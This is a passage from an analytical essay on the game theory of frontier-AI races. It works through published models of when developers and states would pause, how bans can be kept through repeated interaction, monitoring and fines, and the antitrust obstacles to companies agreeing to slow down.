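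Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries and leave unequal payoffs to later work, but their payoffs can be used to work out when a favourite would join an agreement. Suppose one country would come first 80 per cent of the time in a race, but only 60 per cent of the time if both kept to the baseline pace. The agreement lowers its expected payoff by a fifth of 8, or 1.6, so it joins if the shared cost it avoids is greater than that. If the agreement left its chance at 80 per cent, it would join however small the shared cost was. The favourite therefore objects to losing its lead, and a rule that slows everyone down need not take that lead away.

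### A frontrunner that pauses and a laggard that races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* makes its two states unequal from the start. A frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Four variables describe their situation:

- the capability gap between them;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win;
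- technological uncertainty, which gives the less capable state a better chance of winning.

Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a state that raced wins and none if the winner paused. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecasts for outright extinction are nearer 5 per cent.

The paper finds four cases, which it calls worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust they face a stag hunt, where each state does best to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

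The table applies the formulas in the paper's appendix to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1). A lead of 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88 per cent chance of winning if both developers pause.

| Cost of catastrophe (safe win = 1) | Equal states | Lead of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | both race | both race |
| 3 | both pause or both race | frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | both pause or both race | both pause |
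| 10 | both pause | both pause |

When the cost is 3, racing against a paused frontrunner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. For a state that otherwise expects to lose, that gain is worth the added danger. The frontrunner still pauses, because its average payoff is 0.45 if it pauses but only 0.30 if it joins the race, since it would then probably win with an unsafe system.

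A moratorium that binds both states would raise the frontrunner's payoff from 0.45 to 0.88 but lower the laggard's from 0.15 to 0.12. Like X when Z would have stayed out without a ban, the laggard refuses because the other side is already doing what the rule would require of that side. The laggard would lose so little that the frontrunner could easily compensate it. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 would also work, because the laggard would then pause once the harm from a catastrophe passed 2.2, instead of 3.6.

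Inequality can make restraint easier. At a cost of 5, equal states must trust each other to pause, while a frontrunner and a laggard both pause without any trust. The frontrunner has too much to lose by racing, and once it has paused, the laggard's chance of overtaking it is no longer worth the danger.

The frontrunner is so willing to pause partly because, in this model, one of the states still develops superintelligence eventually, and the frontrunner probably gets there first. A permanent ban would be less attractive. If it left each state with half the value of a safe win, the frontrunner would refuse it at a catastrophe cost of 1, because a race would give it about 0.60.

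In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses while the firm behind keeps racing. This adds no danger until the lagging firm catches up, because danger in the model depends only on the most advanced firm. A rule that caps how far any firm may go would let the lagging firm catch up, but a rule that orders every firm to stop would not.

### Three labs and one prize

Competition among companies is less winner-take-all than competition among the states in these models, since a company that comes second in a market rarely loses everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research lets a lab finish earlier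 but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

The labs also compete for a commercial prize in what economists call a logit contest. A lab that takes T months to finish wins with probability e^(−0.075T) divided by the sum of the same expression for all the labs. Only differences in finishing time matter, so if every lab finished a month earlier, nobody's chance would change. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who finish together wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three finish together.

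Gan then asks how much a month of delay must cut the total hazard (roughly, the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small) for a lab to accept the delay. Under a common rule, the answer is 0.25 per cent. This only compensates the labs for receiving their money later, since some lab gets the prize whatever the common speed. A racing lab demands a cut of 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 compensates for the later money, 0.5 arises because the lab counts only a third of the harm from its own speed, and 7.5 compensates for the ground it would lose in the race.

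| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One lab keeps to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the other two | – | 57% |

A lab that restrains itself alone achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. Gan's formulas also imply that its two rivals would finish in about 20 months and the restrained lab in 69, so its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 per cent. A smaller cut by one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of the reduction that the same cut by all three would. If one lab cuts its research share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, whereas the same limit on all three would bring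 it down to 52.

The White House Accord does not slow this race, because it leaves every lab free to choose its research share. The accord's audits might persuade labs to devote more compute to safety, which Gan also tests. When every lab raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Part of the benefit is lost because the labs respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Under a common rule, with the same share devoted to safety, the chance would be 4 per cent.

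These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose the speed in that example. The 8.3 per cent therefore indicates how strong competition would have to be for labs to race at such a risk, not how strong it is. If racing carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the figure would be 1.7 per cent.

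The labs are also identical, which makes the common rule look easier to agree on than it would be if they were unequal. Each has a one-third chance of winning the prize with or without the rule, so none has an advantage to give up. Unequal labs would care how the rule measures speed. A limit on the share of its compute that each lab may use would let a lab with more chips stay ahead, while a limit on the amount would remove that advantage.

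### Would an expected winner refuse?

Many people doubt that a developer or state that expects to win would ever agree to stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". *The Tragedy of Productivity* replies mainly that a catastrophe would strike the winner too. It adds that nobody knows who will win, as DeepSeek's success showed, and that a lead may not last, because others can copy, steal or rediscover what the winner has built.

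Uncertainty about the winner and the lead does less to make a favourite accept limits than the paper suggests. It reduces what a favourite can expect from the race, but a developer with a 55 per cent chance in a field of three is still a favourite. Developers' expected advantages over one another add up to zero, so at least one expects to come out ahead unless all are exactly equal. The case for a favourite to cooperate therefore depends on the risk of catastrophe, and on whether developers take that risk into account. Some say they do. According to Axios, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has absorbed the stakes.

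Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers would race to deploy AGI even if they fully recognised the risk of catastrophe. Suppose deploying first costs 10 and brings a prize of 100 if there is no catastrophe, while the second developer gets nothing. Suppose also that there is an even chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 of harm to each developer. Deploying first is then worth 50 − 500 − 10 = −460, and letting the rival deploy is worth −500, so each developer tries to be first. If the harm were 10,000, deploying first would be worth −4,960 and letting the rival deploy −5,000, so being first would still be better by 40. The size of the harm doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for the leader and the follower.

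This is a strong argument against expecting anyone to stop alone, but it doesn't show that the likely winner would refuse a common rule. If neither developer deploys, both get 0 rather than −460 or −500, and the larger the catastrophe, the more they gain by agreeing. The harm cancels in Tan's model only because Tan treats the rival's deployment as given. Abraham and colleagues treat it as a choice, and in their model a large enough shared harm makes restraint stable.

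Tan calls the range of AGI values in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 20 to 1,020. Within that range, even a developer certain to deploy first would be better off under a ban that everyone obeyed. Above 1,020, that developer would prefer to deploy.

Being second is worse for a developer that thinks its rival's AGI is less likely to be safe than its own. Suppose it puts the chance of safety at 50 per cent for its own AGI and 40 per cent for its rival's, and expects to lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The 10-point difference makes deploying first worth another 100 to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium and sees such reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified their companies' pace. Rival developers can each believe that their own AGI is safer, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the more eager they are to be first.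 Such a developer would still want a ban that its rival was sure to obey, but it would abandon the ban sooner if it doubted its rival's compliance.

Developers may also refuse a ban when they have few competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms expect to profit from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, so all of them would be better off if they could agree to stop. Mergers can make a race safer, but if they take an industry below the critical number, the remaining firms would give up expected profits by accepting a ban.

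Gan's payoff formula can be used to estimate how much of its lead a likely winner would give up. Each lab receives 1 if the industry survives, plus 3 if it wins the prize, all discounted for delay. Suppose one lab is certain to win the race, but the speeds and risks are those Gan finds for identical labs. Racing then carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and is worth about 0.96 to that lab. The common rule would be worth 1.59 to it, even if it had only the same chance of the prize as every other lab. It would therefore accept a rule that wiped out its lead, and would refuse only if the rule left it with less than about a 7 per cent chance of the prize.

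If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 2.87 to a lab that is certain to win, while a common rule that gives every lab an equal chance is worth only 1.71. That lab would refuse any rule that cut its chance of winning below about 79 per cent. A lab with no chance of winning, with or without the rule, would accept it at both levels of risk. If the danger is as great as the AI Futures Project supposes, the objection fails even for a developer sure of winning. At a 25 per cent risk, the objection holds against a rule that erases the leader's advantage, but not against a slowdown that keeps the developers in roughly the same order.

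These estimates count a catastrophe only as the loss of the company's own value. An executive who also cares about surviving the catastrophe would give up more of the company's lead.

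## Can developers keep a common rule without an outside enforcer?

A developer may prefer a ban to unrestricted use and still break it. If developers X, Y and Z privately gain 11, 7 and 5 from using a capability, and each use harms all three by 4, X is 1 better off under a ban than when everyone uses it. But X would get 7 by breaking the ban while Y and Z kept it. If the three interacted only once, all of them would cheat. States have no court that can hold them to a promise, and US law might not let companies make one. The remaining incentive to keep the ban is that the developers expect to interact again, so one that cheats now has something to lose later.

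### What a cheat loses later

Suppose the three developers decide each year whether to use the technique, and at the end of the year they all learn who used it. They follow what game theorists call a grim trigger, in which everyone abstains until someone cheats, after which everyone uses the technique every year. The threat is believable because in any single year each developer does best by using the technique, whatever the others do.

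A developer that obeys gets 0 every year. A cheat gets b − c in the first year and b − nc in every later year, when all n developers use the technique. How much those later years matter depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a developer values the next period against the present one. A loss of 1 in every future year weighs d + d² + d³ + …, which adds up to d/(1 − d). So cheating doesn't pay if

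b − c ≤ (nc − b) × d/(1 − d),

and solving for d gives

d ≥ (b − c) / ((n − 1)c).

This is the compliance condition, the requirement that a developer that has joined the agreement prefer obeying to cheating.

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from cheating in the first year (b − c) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Loss in every later year (nc − b) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Lowest discount factor at which it obeys | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

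Developer X gains the most by cheating and loses the least if the ban collapses. X will obey only if it values next year at least seven eighths as much as this year, while Z will obey even if it values next year one eighth as much. If all three developers are equally patient, the ban holds as long as X is willing to obey it.

A discount factor of 0.875 corresponds to demanding a return of about 14 per cent a year. An established company could accept that, but one whose investors expect faster growth might not. The discount factor must also account for doubts about how long the arrangement will last. If X discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and sees a 10 per cent chance each year that an outside event will make the agreement irrelevant, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so it cheats because this is below 0.875.

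A developer that loses from the ban will not obey it, however patient it is. The required discount factor is below 1 only when b is less than nc, which is also when the ban benefits that developer. If X's private gain were 15, it would need a discount factor of 1.375. The threat must also come from developers that would carry it out. If Z's private gain were 2, Z would abstain even after X had cheated, so X would earn 3 a year from then on and have no reason to obey.

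Competition for the same customers makes the ban easier to keep. If each developer also loses the average of what its rivals gain, X still earns 7 by cheating first, but afterwards it loses 7 a year instead of 1, so it obeys at a discount factor of 0.5. A pact between Y and Z alone, without this competition, is harder to keep than the full ban. Y needs a discount factor of 0.75 to obey it, because Y would lose only Z's restraint by cheating.

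The grim trigger has a well-known weakness. After X has cheated, Y loses 5 a year and Z loses 7 by carrying out the threat, and all three would be better off returning to the ban. If X expects to be forgiven, the threat won't deter it. The developers could instead agree to punish a cheat for a fixed time. With a discount factor of 0.95, one year of general use is enough to deter Y or Z, but deterring X takes nine. Over nine years, Y would lose 45 and Z would lose 63 to punish a cheat from which X gained 7. And if the shared harm is a chance of catastrophe, the developers may not survive to resume the ban.

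The repeated game also starts from scratch every year, so cheating in one year gives X no head start in the next, but real AI developers keep what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in both of their papers, which differ in whether a firm that has stopped can start again.

### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same steady speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops can never restart. Once both have stopped, they no longer risk the disaster that would end their profits, and they keep earning from what they have built.

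A firm whose rival has already stopped will carry on if another month of progress would raise its profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent chance of losing them all. As the technology grows more dangerous, the risk outweighs the gain and the firm stops. The point where this happens for a firm level with its rival is a ceiling on the race, provided each firm sees at once when the other stops. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. Both are better off stopping there than carrying on together, so no equilibrium goes further, and neither firm needs to threaten the other.

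The firms race for longer than they would if they could bind themselves to stop, because each ignores the profits that its own progress takes from the other. The lower limit on the stopping time is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In one example, where two firms share a market according to how advanced each is, the formulas give a lower limit of about 1.9 units of time and a ceiling of about 3.5.

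If a firm stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the rival pulls ahead and keeps creating danger in the meantime. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's main example, where racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, this requires news of a stop to take at least 15 units on average to arrive. If news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop, although each may wait for a while in the hope that the other will stop first.

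Those firms are certain that their rival is rational and would stop in response. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop whatever happens. They call such a rival "crazy", but a firm that thought the danger imaginary would behave in the same way. When news takes two units of time on average, the same example has three zones of trust:

- If each firm sees less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
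- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- Above 17 per cent, a willing firm would rather stop first than face a certain race to disaster. Two willing firms may still both hold out for ever, but the chance of this is limited. If each sees a 50 per cent chance that the other is willing, it is at most about 4 per cent.

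These percentages are low because disaster is so close in the example that pursuing safety is worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. If racing took nearly twice as long to end in disaster, the chance would have to be about 44 per cent, under the same formulas, for any equilibrium to avoid the race.

As news gets faster, matters can get worse before they get better. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop (odds of 0.09 to 1). The table shows the values of four plans a firm might follow, calculated with the paper's formulas and given as multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time.

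| Plan | News takes 3.3 on average | News takes 1 | News takes 0.33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race for ever against a racing rival | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop at the same moment as a willing rival | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Let a willing rival stop, and follow once the news arrives | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Stop first, and hope that the rival follows | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.27 |

When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, stopping at an agreed moment is better than waiting for proof, so willing firms can stop together. When the news takes 1 unit of time, waiting is better, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first is also too risky, so both race. When the news takes a third of a unit, stopping first is better than racing for ever, and some willing firms will do it. Early stopping is possible when news arrives at a rate below about 0.43 per unit of time or above about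 1.79, but not in between. Even instant news doesn't guarantee early stopping at this level of trust, because two willing firms could still race to disaster up to 30 per cent of the time.

This analysis assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop. An appendix covers AI models that remain dangerous after development ends. In that case, firms are deterred only by the danger that further progress would add, so a high but constant danger doesn't stop them. Raising the danger by the same amount at every stage prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

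### Keeping pace with safety research

A real company can restart a training run whenever it likes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, therefore lets each firm change its speed at any time, up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady speed below that maximum, and its progress sets the threshold up to which firms can advance without danger. Once the leading firm is past the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk may grow the further past it the firm gets. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold does.

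In the paper's main example, safety research moves at half the maximum speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress shrinks them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by half the difference, or 0.5. But if the rival will race regardless, a firm adds half of 2, or 1, to its own profit growth by racing too. The outcome depends on how 0.5 and 1 compare with the rate of disaster that racing brings, averaged over the race.

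If that rate is below 0.5, both firms profit from racing and they cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both would rather pace together, but neither will slow down if its rival keeps racing, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above 1, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

At a rate of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each of two level firms and racing is worth 0.345. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, the firm that slowed gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. The risk of this 1.5 per cent loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though racing gives each of them 14 per cent less than pacing would.

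Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less by matching its speed. If safety research moved at four fifths of the maximum speed, the two boundaries would drop from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. More patient firms are also more willing to pace.

But firms can act too late. If they are already past the threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would pause only if the wait were shorter than about a ninth of the average time before racing ends in disaster. The firms in this example are very impatient, and more patient ones would accept a longer wait.

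Firms can also sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which any departure sets off a permanent race. Unlike X, they don't have to meet a separate patience condition, because a rival responds as soon as a firm speeds up. Shortening the period in the repeated game has the same effect. If developers could respond within a week instead of a year, X's discount factor would be close to 1 and it would obey the rule.

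Secrecy makes racing tempting again, because a firm whose rivals learn of its models only on release can build a lead before they respond. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9, pacing can be sustained only if capabilities stay hidden for less than about 0.61 units of time, roughly half the average time before racing ends in disaster. If the rate is above 1, pacing can be sustained no matter how long capabilities stay hidden.

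Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside the company. Altman had already promised something similar in September, when he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing and said that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to the post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Whether this helps depends on what the evaluators may tell rivals, since a rival can't respond to progress it doesn't know about.

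### Firms with unequal gains

The main results of both papers are for two firms with the same payoff function. The appendices of *Racing to Ruin* extend the ceiling to any number of firms, but the firms are still identical.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also has a more general result, in which each firm has its own profit function. Two firms that start level can pace forever if and only if each does better by pacing than by racing at every stage, provided the rate of disaster is low enough that racing remains a believable threat. Fudenberg and Koh don't apply this result to unequal firms, but it is easy to do. Suppose progress makes one firm's profits grow at a rate of 2.5 and its rival's at a rate of 2. The first firm prefers pacing only if the rate of disaster is at least 0.75, while the rival prefers it from 0.5. At a rate of 0.6, the rival would like to pace but can't, because the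 first firm prefers to race. At 0.9, both pace. The firm with more to gain from racing therefore decides whether they pace, as X does.

Secrecy widens the difference between the firms. Applying the same formula to the more profitable firm at a rate of 0.9 cuts the longest tolerable period of hiding from 0.61 to about 0.15. This is an extrapolation, because the proof about hidden capabilities covers only identical firms. The result with separate profit functions applies only when the firms start level, so it doesn't cover a leader and a laggard that also have different amounts to gain.

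If firms benefited unequally, the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* would probably hold in a weaker form. Each firm would have its own ceiling, and beyond the higher of the two, either firm would stop as soon as the other did. The race could still reach that higher ceiling, because the firm with more to gain would continue after its rival had stopped.

The zones of trust are harder to extend. A firm that gains more from racing needs more trust before it will stop, and both firms need enough trust to stop together. Inequality may also destroy trust directly. If Y doesn't know whether X gains 11 or 15, it can't tell whether X would keep to a ban if it were patient enough or would never accept one. An X that would never accept a ban is as bad for Y as the "crazy" rival, even though it is rational.

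### Why the companies don't just sign a contract

Developers would need none of this patience or trust if they had an enforceable contract, because a penalty of more than 7 would deter even X from breaking the rule. But such a contract may be illegal in the United States, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, such as agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

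The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Advance commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defectors make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that competitors made an agreement.

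Courts have grounds to suspect such an arrangement, because economists use the same repeated game to explain how a cartel keeps prices high without a contract. There, cheating means cutting prices rather than using the restricted technique. X, Y and Z could in principle follow a grim trigger without agreeing to it, each responding only to what the others did, but they would have to settle what counts as cheating and how long a punishment lasts, and it is hard to see how they could do that without talking.

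Developers may not be able to defend an agreement against antitrust law by arguing that it improves safety. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not party to any transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

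The companies were sued within a week of speaking up for pacing. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in his essay of 12 September, where he asked the government to mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them with a "narrow waiver", as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that an agreement to slow progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

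The plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They also cite the July statement "Pacing the Frontier" as a sign of earlier coordination (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The statement is weak evidence of that, since employees signed it and it asked for government action. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption (ETV Bharat).

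The companies say that each would gladly stop if the others did. If they are right, they are in a stag hunt, and an essay and a few approving replies on social media might give each company all the assurance it needs to slow down. These statements seem to be weak evidence of a pact, but they could have much the same effect as the agreement that the plaintiffs allege. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would change nothing.

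Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because the industry is already concentrated and safety could become a cover for ordinary collusion. He would rather have the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission spell out when a court should weigh a pause on its merits instead of condemning it outright. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance would make federal enforcement more predictable, but much of the legal risk would remain, because state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy and customers can sue too, as they did in the September case.

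If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution but sees no sign that one is coming. It would also provide the outside enforcer that developers lack, but only for those subject to American law.

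## How much monitoring does a ban need when some have more to gain by cheating?

In the repeated game between developers X, Y and Z, everyone learned at the end of each year who had used the restricted technique. Real developers train their models in private, so cheating might go unnoticed for years. To sustain a ban, monitoring must lead every developer, including the one with the most to gain, to expect to lose more than it gains by cheating, but it doesn't have to expose every violation.

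### The chance of detection

Suppose that in any year when a developer cheats, the others detect it with probability p. If they do, everyone permanently goes back to using the technique. The others can't detect cheating from the harm it does, because that harm may be a small chance of a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

As before, a year of cheating earns a developer b − c, and the end of the ban costs it nc − b in every later year. But it now bears that cost only with probability p, so cheating doesn't pay if

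b − c ≤ p × (nc − b) × d/(1 − d),

and solving for p gives

p ≥ (1 − d)(b − c) / (d(nc − b)).

A developer that plans to cheat every year until the others notice faces the same condition, because its position is the same after each year it goes undetected. If p is 1, the formula gives the same discount factors as when everyone sees all cheating.

The table uses private gains of 11, 7 and 5, a harm of c = 4 and a discount factor of 0.95.

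| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from a year of cheating (b − c) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Loss in every year after detection (nc − b) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Lowest yearly chance of detection that deters | 37% | 3.2% | 0.75% |

X gains just over twice as much from the technique as Z does, but deterring X takes a chance of detection 49 times as high. A larger private gain raises the required chance in two ways, because the developer profits more from cheating and loses less if the ban collapses.

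Near the top of the range, a small increase in private gain sharply raises the detection rate a ban needs. If X gained 11.5 instead of 11, the others would have to detect its cheating 79 per cent of the time, and at 11.6 they would have to detect it every time. Between 11.6 and 12, X would still prefer the ban to a free-for-all, but no amount of monitoring would make it obey. A regulator that designed monitoring for the average gain of about 7.7 would aim to detect cheating 4.5 per cent of the time, which is enough for Y and Z but far too little for X.

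A uniform rule does not require uniform inspections. Suppose an inspection always exposes cheating by the developer inspected. Giving every developer a 37 per cent chance of a visit takes 1.1 inspections a year on average. Giving each developer only the chance needed to deter it takes 0.41, nearly all of them at X. X may object to being inspected more often, but that would be the others' only reason to pay for additional visits to Y and Z.

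False alarms make a ban harder to sustain. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the ban collapses because inspectors wrongly accuse somebody when everyone has obeyed. Developers then have less reason to obey, because the ban may collapse even if they do. For X to obey, the chance of a collapse in a year when it cheats must be at least 77 per cent, up from 37 per cent without false alarms. For Y, the minimum rises from 3.2 to 11 per cent. Inspectors could avoid false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they would then miss more real cheating.

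### How large a fine?

Ending the ban is a clumsy punishment for cheating because it hurts Y and Z more than it hurts X. If a government can fine the cheater instead, the ban can continue. A fine deters cheating if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least b − c. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, deterring X takes a fine of 70, deterring Y takes 30 and deterring Z takes 10. A fine of 30 would not deter X, which would gain 7 by cheating and lose only 3 on average in fines.

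So a single fine for everyone has to be 70. Y and Z lose nothing from this as long as they obey and inspectors make no mistakes. But if each developer had a 1 per cent chance each year of being wrongly fined, it would lose 0.7 a year on average, which is most of the 1 that X gains from the ban.

A large enough fine also deters a developer that doesn't fear the ban's collapse. If X gained 15 from the technique, it would welcome the end of the ban, but a fine of 110 would still deter it from cheating. X would never have agreed to such a rule, though, so this works only if a government can impose it.

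Since deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection, doubling the fine seems to allow half as many inspections. But it may not reduce cheating, because the regulator may respond to the fine too. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 1 and catching X is worth 5 to it. If the regulator expected X to obey, it would not inspect, and X would then cheat. In equilibrium both act unpredictably, and X cheats a fifth of the time, so the expected value of an inspection equals its cost. The regulator inspects half the time with a fine of 14 and a quarter of the time with a fine of 28, but X's rate of cheating is the same in both cases.

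Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), laboratory experiments confirm that higher penalties reduce inspection, although offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. A regulator can escape the paradox by committing in advance to a rate of inspection. The 37 per cent for X applies when the regulator makes this commitment. If it can't, it can reward a separate body for inspecting, though the inspectors may collude with the firms.

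### Two countries and the price of monitoring

The case of X, Y and Z assumes that monitoring costs nothing and that every year of the ban is the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* drops both assumptions. Gan wrote it to test agreements such as Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. In the model, a leader and a follower both stop making their AI more capable and continue their safety research, but either can secretly resume capability work.

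Each country values survival at 1 and control over the technology at another 4, and expects half of that control if both race or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It advances and the other country never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
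| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret programme in time restarts its own, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Deterring cheating therefore requires at least a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery. At that chance, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as obeying.

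Discovery is timely if it comes within the response window, the period in which the other country can still restart before it loses its position. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that would expose a secret programme. The chance of no finding during a window of w months is e^(−mw), so a 32 per cent chance of discovery requires mw to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319, or one finding every 31 months on average.

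That is very light monitoring for a treaty on which survival may depend. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would require six times as much monitoring.

In the example, monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if that much monitoring is enough to deter cheating, which requires a response window of at least 6.9 months.

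### Why time runs out

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, so the response window is initially 12 months. Catching up takes longer than the six-month gap suggests because about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing what the leader has already discovered, and this source shrinks to nothing as the gap closes.

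The pause freezes what both countries' AI can do, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and closes the same gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
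| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

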